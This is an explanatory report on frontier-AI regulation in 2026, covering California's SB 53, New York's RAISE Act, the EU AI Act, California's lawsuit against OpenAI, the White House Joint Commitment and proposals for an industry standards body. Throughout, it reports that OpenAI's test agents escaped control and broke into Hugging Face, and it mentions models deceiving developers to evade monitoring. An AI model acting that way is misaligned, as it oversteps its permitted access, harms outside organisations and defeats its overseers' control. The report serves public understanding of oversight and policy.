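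OpenAI has two safety frameworks, an older voluntary one and the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published for legal purposes in May 2026. In the newer framework, it promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI then released three models without publishing any tiers: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did publish assessments under its voluntary framework. These didn't cover loss of control, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer.

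OpenAI says it is confident it complies with SB 53 and that the newer document only explains how its existing practices fit the law. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a specific promise to assign tiers. No court has ruled on the question, and only California's attorney general can bring a case. If the Midas Project is right about all three releases and each counts as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

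### Money and positions in politics

Companies can also respond to a law by trying to change it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on frontier models, and the governor vetoed it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the bill would have required yearly independent audits and set penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $500 million to train, the penalties would have been up to $50 million and $150 million.

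Lawmakers also softened its replacement, SB 53. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, excluded contractors from whistleblower protections, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. In New York, amendments cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalties by 90%.

The developers' spending on lobbying has grown quickly. According to their federal disclosures, OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, but much of that went to issues other than AI.

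Campaign spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political group that wants one light national standard for AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The first politician it publicly targeted was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state elections in 2026. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million, 20 times SB 53's maximum penalty, in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

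The companies have also disagreed about pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the White House to support it. Anthropic opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 that July. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A White House official defended the policy in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026), arguing that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would weaken America in the global AI race. Conflicting laws are a fair concern in principle, but New York amended its law largely to match California's.

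### Companies that asked for rules

Anthropic argued for SB 53 by saying that AI was advancing too fast to wait for Congress, and that without a common requirement, companies would be tempted to disclose less to compete. The race models support this reasoning.

Support for a law is better evidence of good faith when the law would require something the company doesn't already do. SB 53 arguably required little new of Anthropic, which already published a framework, and mainly burdened rivals that didn't. Illinois's audit law meets the test reasonably well. Beier and MacCarthy report that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, when almost no developer let a genuinely independent party review its safety evaluations.

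OpenAI's position has changed the most. It had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In August 2026, about six weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it said that lawmakers should amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company may have learnt from the incident, or it may have expected tougher rules and wanted a say in them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also supported a comprehensive federal bill, which Congress has not passed.

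The Future of Life Institute found that the reassuring public statements of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' positions on legislation.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. (An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law, so SB 53 may still play a part.)

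One likely reason California relied on older laws is that the attack probably wasn't a reportable "critical safety incident" under SB 53, its new law on frontier AI. The law was written for incidents like this one, which did more than any other to alarm governments in 2026. But it counts loss of control over a model only if that causes death or bodily injury, and the agents hurt nobody physically. The damage was also far below the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The closest fit is a provision for models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, but it applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

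California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI tested models without proper oversight, despite knowing they were dangerous, and misled the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found. The state is seeking money and a court order to stop the risky testing.

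California served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, at the end of September, according to the state Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department alleges that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with published material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe every incident it knew of. Yet OpenAI had voluntarily shared detailed transcripts with METR and Redwood Research.

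OpenAI may be more open with researchers it has chosen than with officials who can punish it. Any defendant's lawyers would advise caution once a lawsuit looked likely. But the researchers studied only a week of events, which OpenAI had selected, while the state was asking about all of them. Legal pressure seems to have produced less detail about each incident but a better idea of how many there were. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general, and the complaint gives only the state's side. For instance, the state alleges that OpenAI discovered the attack through a notice from Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI credits an alert about its network.

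### Europe's first test

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that broke out of tests and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission says only that it has asked both companies for information and is assessing their answers.

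Europe's experience with voluntary disclosure resembles California's. According to the Euronews report summarised in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, it asked whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't escape.

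A fine is far from certain. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Act doesn't apply to the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that they could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but this phrase was meant for deliberate product trials, and nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to leave the laboratory.

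The exemption makes sense for an experiment that can't affect anyone else, but much less once agents are running code on another company's servers. If the lawyers are right, the Act doesn't cover the testing stage, when companies often switch off safeguards and when OpenAI's agents did the most damage in 2026. Timing is also a problem, because the break-in at Hugging Face ended about three weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

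### How regulators fail

European institutions began debating the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The Commission could not fine a developer of a general-purpose model until more than five years after that debate began. A leading AI company may release several models while a legislature holds hearings, so some rules will be out of date when they take effect. Beier and MacCarthy criticise the thresholds based on computing power as arbitrary because they measure the size of a training run instead of its risks. As a partial remedy, California requires a state department to review SB 53's definitions every year from January 2027, though the department can only recommend changes.

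Expertise is also scarce. New York's new AI office announced its first full-time employee in September 2026, about three months before the office was due to start overseeing some of the world's richest companies. Its deputy director, Marc Gilman, previously ran compliance at an AI security company. Recruiting from industry is the quickest way for a regulator to acquire knowledge, but it can bring in the industry's assumptions. The office will charge developers a fee to help cover its costs. New York's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

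Capture by established companies is harder to detect. SB 53 doesn't fit well with the usual worry that they support expensive rules to keep out newcomers, because most of its duties and all of its fines don't apply to smaller developers. The weakening of both state laws fits another kind of capture, in which companies accept regulation once it requires little of them. But it doesn't prove capture, since lawmakers may have found the objections convincing or needed the changes to pass any law.

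Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues more broadly that governments can't control the development of advanced AI. Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that forecasts the weather. Koonin adds that countries will break any agreement that makes them give up military or economic advantage, and that the benefits of AI will make voters impatient with restraint.

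The first of these claims seems too strong for frontier models. Koonin's example, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on rented computers, could escape notice. But the largest training runs need huge numbers of chips, and so few companies make or own these that governments at least know where to look. Koonin's argument is stronger for models a few months behind the frontier and for what foreign governments do in secret. He also accepts that domestic oversight can make a country's companies more transparent and accountable, which is most of what SB 53 attempts.

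Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, thinks SB 53's lack of detailed rules is arguably a strength, because officials would probably write the wrong technical standards into law. But the lack of detail also lets companies write standards that they are sure to meet, as Anthropic's thinner document shows.

### Why the evidence is still weak

By December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for 11 months, the Commission had had fining powers for four months, and the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect. None of the investigations or lawsuits described above had produced a fine, so nobody yet knows how companies behave after being penalised, which may matter more than how they behave beforehand.

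The laws' effects are also hard to separate from those of other events. About eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but Karnofsky had been arguing for that change since long before. OpenAI tightened its monitoring in the same summer that Europe's fines became possible, but the attack on Hugging Face is a more obvious cause. Companies also prepare for laws before they take effect, as Anthropic and Meta did, so comparing their conduct before and after that date would miss part of the effect.

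There is also no good comparison group. Almost every leading Western developer falls under at least one of these laws, and the companies least affected by them are mostly Chinese and differ in many other ways. Comparing two documents from the same company avoids some of these problems, because the company's size, leaders and competitors are the same for both. Anthropic's two frameworks are therefore better evidence than most, but they show only one company's response to one law.

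Much of what companies report to California is confidential. SB 53 exempts incident reports and assessments of internal models from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't check whether developers are reporting honestly. The state must publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027.

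## The case for and against letting the AI industry police itself

In the second half of 2026, leading American AI companies tried to police themselves through a pledge at the White House and a plan for a standards body that they would run. Congress passed no law on frontier AI in those months, so national policy still rests mostly on promises. Many people consider the promises too weak but disagree about what should replace them.

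### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the document's four promises. The document set no dates, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that on 3 December the companies and a White House task force agreed on some dates.

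| Promise | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and to stop it from hacking | Announce a roadmap by 31 December; have minimum internal standards by 31 January |
| An internal team to check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December |
| An independent auditor or evaluator to assess the controls | Hire one by 31 December; no date for finishing the work |
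| An independent board committee to receive reports from both | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January |

The clause about hacking is a direct response to the break-in at Hugging Face that July. If OpenAI had had working versions of the first two controls, someone would probably have stopped its test in June.

The promise of an outside auditor is weaker than it sounds because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what its controls are intended to do. A company with lax controls could pass if they worked as designed. Certification under Responsible Care had the same limitation. The AI companies must also hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards to audit.

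Some auditors are uneasy about this too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that careful auditors need protection from careless ones who undercut them. Both pieces come from firms that would gain from rules against cheap competitors. The worry is still reasonable, because PwC reported favourably on Facebook's privacy controls before the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

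The accord carries no penalty, and Trump called it "morally binding". But in October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. One of the task force's leaders is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it used this power to fine Facebook. A developer that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor might therefore face a penalty under consumer law, although nobody has tested this.

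### The bills that failed

Senators made several attempts to pass a binding law that September. In the middle of the month John Kennedy, a Republican, sought unanimous consent to advance an AI Emergency Button Act without the usual debate. A single objection defeats such a request, and the Senate blocked the bill, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). About two weeks later a Republican objection blocked a separate AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

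The most ambitious proposal, drafted by a bipartisan group of senators, never became a bill. It would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On the day of the White House signing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the senators might not introduce it before the November election.

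This sequence is a small test of the theory that firms make promises to head off a law. If the theory is right, the promises should have weakened once the bills failed, but the companies added dates two months later. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the dates commit the companies to little and the threat of law remained. California had sued OpenAI in November, and the European Commission was preparing its own investigations.

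The White House also has an older voluntary scheme. Under an executive order from June, developers can give the government up to a month before release to examine their most advanced models for national security risks, according to Newsday (2026). The details are confidential, and in September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish them (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Until he does, outsiders can hardly judge whether the scheme has any effect.

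### The planned standards body

Federal supervision was central to the idea of an industry body from the start. In June Google proposed an "independent, federally overseen, industry-backed organization" to set safety standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits, according to its president of global affairs, Walker (2026). On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a more detailed version. Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved itself, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

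The White House considered a similar plan and drafted an executive order. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. Zuckerberg is reported to have personally advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

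The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were in discussions before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. By late September they had a provisional name for the body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a plan to launch it without government oversight.

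The body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and specify how companies should carry out the promises they have already made. The last two tasks would fill gaps in the Joint Commitment. The working group had not decided whether the body should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. Candidates under discussion for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

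Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be among the first companies assessed, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had already accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

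The three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The detailed reporting on it dates from September, so their progress by December is unclear.

### How FINRA works, and how it has failed

FINRA, the model for the planned body, is part of a system of self-regulation that the United States has used in finance since 1934. Brokers must join FINRA, which can fine or ban them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Large rule changes go through public comment and usually take a few months, which is faster than a legislature but slow by a software company's standards. The SEC also requires most of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry.

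| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The three companies' plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary, then a condition of release in the US | Undecided |
| Government supervision | SEC approves rules and can overrule decisions | Intended | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans | Exclusion from the US market, once review is compulsory | Not set out |
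| Checks on members | Regular inspections | Up to 30 days of tests before each release | Support for outside tests; own tests undecided |
| Shelter from competition law | Yes, through federal law | Would depend on legislation | None through federal law |

Under the plan, a body would write standards, as FINRA does, but would lack most of the powers that make brokers follow FINRA's standards. The July proposal was for the body to acquire those powers gradually. A body without government oversight could still acquire them, but only if Congress or the White House later changed its mind.

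Even with its full powers, FINRA has failed badly at times. In 1994, when share prices moved in eighths of a dollar (12.5 cents), two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market hardly ever quoted odd eighths for many leading shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police those dealers. Thomas notes that the SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats reserved for the public.

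FINRA also missed the fraud of Bernard Madoff, who ran a member firm and had once chaired Nasdaq. The SEC missed it too, despite repeated complaints from outsiders, so adding a supervisor doesn't guarantee that fraud will be caught. After the fraud collapsed in 2008, FINRA created an office for whistleblowers.

Thomas sees this history as an advantage because a new body could copy the reforms without repeating the scandals. That is fair, but the economists caught the dealers only because share prices are public, and outsiders have no comparable record of what happens inside an AI lab. Defrauded investors can also get some of their money back, whereas some harms from AI may be impossible to undo.

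### Voluntary rules for now

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the Joint Commitment "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions open. Trump defended it by saying that the models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them. Duball reports that he praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing" and said that agencies such as the FBI would catch people who misused AI. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, added that technical progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete.

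A stronger version of this argument comes from people who want a regulator. Former AI officials of the National Security Agency and the federal standards agency, writing with others in the Council on Foreign Relations article, concede that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models soon reach the top score on a benchmark, testers don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can be out of date after the next update. A law that required today's tests might make companies spend years on tests that turn out to measure the wrong thing. Companies can replace a bad test much faster than lawmakers can change a law. Zuckerberg also described the accord as a start, so accepting it doesn't rule out a law later.

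Weak measurement also makes self-regulation worse, because it leaves more to the judgement of the company that wants to release the model, as in OpenAI's disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

### An industry body under government supervision

Thomas argues that any regulator of frontier AI has to solve four problems: competition pushes companies to cut back on safety, the companies know far more than officials do, the technology changes faster than the law, and some of the harm would be irreversible. A supervised industry body addresses all four at least partly. Compulsory membership means no company loses customers by being careful, because its rivals face the same rules. Staff on loan from the labs can help write those rules, and members' fees can pay market salaries.

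The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes every major American lab except xAI, would become the self-regulatory body, and Congress would require every company above some level of computing power, revenue or research spending to join it. Congress would also create a new agency with the final say over the Forum's rules and penalties, partly because the Constitution limits how much public power Congress can hand to a private group. The agency could also sue to suspend a dangerous model if the Forum failed to act.

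Thomas calls this "the most politically viable path to regulation". Industry wants one national law in place of many state laws, people worried about safety want rules with penalties, and neither side can get its way without the other. This view seems to have been optimistic, since the bipartisan draft offered roughly that bargain and still stalled in September.

Google's June proposal resembles Thomas's but lacks the feature Thomas relies on most, mandatory audits. Because Google's audits would be voluntary, a careless company could decline to take part.

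### Private regulators with a licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed what they call regulatory markets. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete for their business. The government could withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients fell short of those outcomes.

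Having private regulators compete for developers' business has an advantage over both an agency and a single industry body, because a regulator that invents a cheaper or more accurate test can win clients with it. No one has to know in advance which method is best. But developers may prefer the least demanding regulator. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuers of risky bonds paid for the ratings.

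Only a good check on results can prevent this, but Thomas objects that the government would have to run its own tests to know whether the private ones were valid, which would duplicate the technical work. A California bill, SB 813, takes a similar approach but makes participation voluntary. Developers that pass a licensed verifier's checks would receive some protection from lawsuits.

### Direct law

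Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wants Congress to require safety testing, independent audits and incident reports, and to let regulators take dangerous systems off the market. It made this case after Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies responded to the Hugging Face attack by announcing another voluntary alliance (*AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work*). Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, likewise wants to ensure that labs make decisions in the public interest (*Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*).

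The main attraction of direct government regulation is that an official with no stake in a product can stop it. The nuclear operators' institute depended on a regulator with that power. Direct regulation also lets people whom voters can remove decide how much risk to accept. Thomas cites a poll in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slowed.

### Legal liability

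Liability requires the least knowledge from officials, because a court doesn't have to predict which model will cause harm or prescribe how to test it. If developers expect to pay for the damage, they have a reason to use what they know about their own models, including things they would never tell a regulator. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on the internet and society at Harvard, told NPR that reducing the risks requires "robust legal liability" along with regulation and an end to the race between developers.

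Companies already take the prospect of lawsuits seriously. In documents for its planned public share sale, Anthropic warned investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", which gives them a reason to ask about safety.

### Who knows enough to judge

Defenders of self-regulation are right that the companies have most of the expertise. The Council on Foreign Relations article supports this, describing people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way as the scarcest resource. New York's new AI office, which has only its first full-time employee, is an extreme example of the difficulty of staffing government oversight.

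But much of the companies' advantage in knowledge comes from access that outsiders lack. Outside testers can usually examine a model only if its developer allows it, under a confidentiality agreement, and must renegotiate for each release. When OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts, the two groups produced a detailed account of what its agents had done. A law guaranteeing access would therefore narrow the knowledge gap without the government hiring anyone. The shortage of skilled people would still affect every proposal, because licensed auditors and an industry body would recruit from the same small group.

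### Whether competitors can be bound

The three founders of the planned standards body used about 74% of the computing power that Epoch AI attributes to the five leading Western developers, so by that measure the body would cover most American frontier AI development. But they also have the highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, while Meta and xAI are well behind. Voluntary bodies tend to attract the firms that need them least, as the voluntary programmes that followed Responsible Care often did. Meta and xAI did sign the Joint Commitment, but it requires much less of them.

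Competition law makes it harder for companies to bind one another. If three rivals agree to delay their models, the delay hurts customers, and an excluded competitor such as Cohere can allege a conspiracy. Members of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, can agree on standards because Congress set up the system. The planned AI body would have no such protection, so its lawyers may steer it towards rules on reporting and testing and away from any rule that holds a product back.

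None of the proposals fully covers foreign developers. The United States could require Chinese companies to pass a test before they sell to Americans, but it can't easily stop people from downloading an open-weight model. This gap limits what any domestic system can achieve, but it is a weaker reason to prefer voluntary rules over binding ones, because a voluntary pledge doesn't cover those developers either.

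### Whether harm can be repaired afterwards

Liability works well for a leaked file or a defective chatbot, where a court can identify the victim and the developer can pay. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability works badly for a catastrophe. Insurance only partly solves this. According to Thomas, the private insurers of American nuclear plants together offer policies of $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. Such a policy would cover 0.5% of the damage from a $100 billion disaster.

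One proposal is to make companies pay extra damages for near misses. Suppose a firm with $20 billion in assets creates a 1% risk of a $100 billion disaster. The firm could not pay $80 billion of the damage, which leaves an expected cost of $800 million uncovered. If near misses were ten times as likely as the disaster, an extra $8 billion in damages for each would cover that amount. The firm could afford those damages, and they would give it a reason to prevent the disaster.

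A court would first have to decide what counts as a near miss, which is difficult. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify because agents escaped their developer's control, or it might be an ordinary break-in by unusual means. The court would then have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. A jury also seems unlikely to award $8 billion over an incident in which nobody was hurt. Preventing irreversible harm probably requires someone with the power to stop a release in advance, which is why supporters of direct law and of a supervised industry body have more in common with each other than with supporters of liability alone.

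### Whether a dozen firms would capture their regulator

FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so no single broker matters much to it. Thomas expects an AI equivalent to have perhaps a dozen members, each rich and politically powerful, and would give every one a seat on the board. Outvoting 12 members would take 13 independent directors. Those directors would also have to stay independent, and the Council on Foreign Relations article describes a "composition drift" at FINRA, in which public directors gradually acquire conflicts of interest. The article recommends that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for any of the work of deciding what counts as safe.

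Paid auditors would be even more exposed to pressure from the companies they audit. If the six signatories of the Joint Commitment divided their business equally among three audit firms, each firm would have two clients, and losing one would cost it half its income from this work. An auditor in that position needs either strong integrity or a government that can revoke its licence to resist that pressure.

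Thomas makes two reasonable points in reply. A small industry is easier to watch, because officials and journalists don't have to track thousands of firms. And although big companies often use regulation to keep out small ones, frontier models already cost so much that compliance adds little to the expense. The second point is less convincing for open-weight developers, which build cheaper models and worry that their rivals will decide what counts as safe.

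Capture is also a risk for the alternatives. Companies lobbied against California's and New York's laws, and lawmakers weakened both. If the reports about the executive order are accurate, objections from two chief executives helped stop federal supervision before it began. A supervised industry body would at least have to publish its proposed rules and take public comments, whereas Zuckerberg could advise the president in private.
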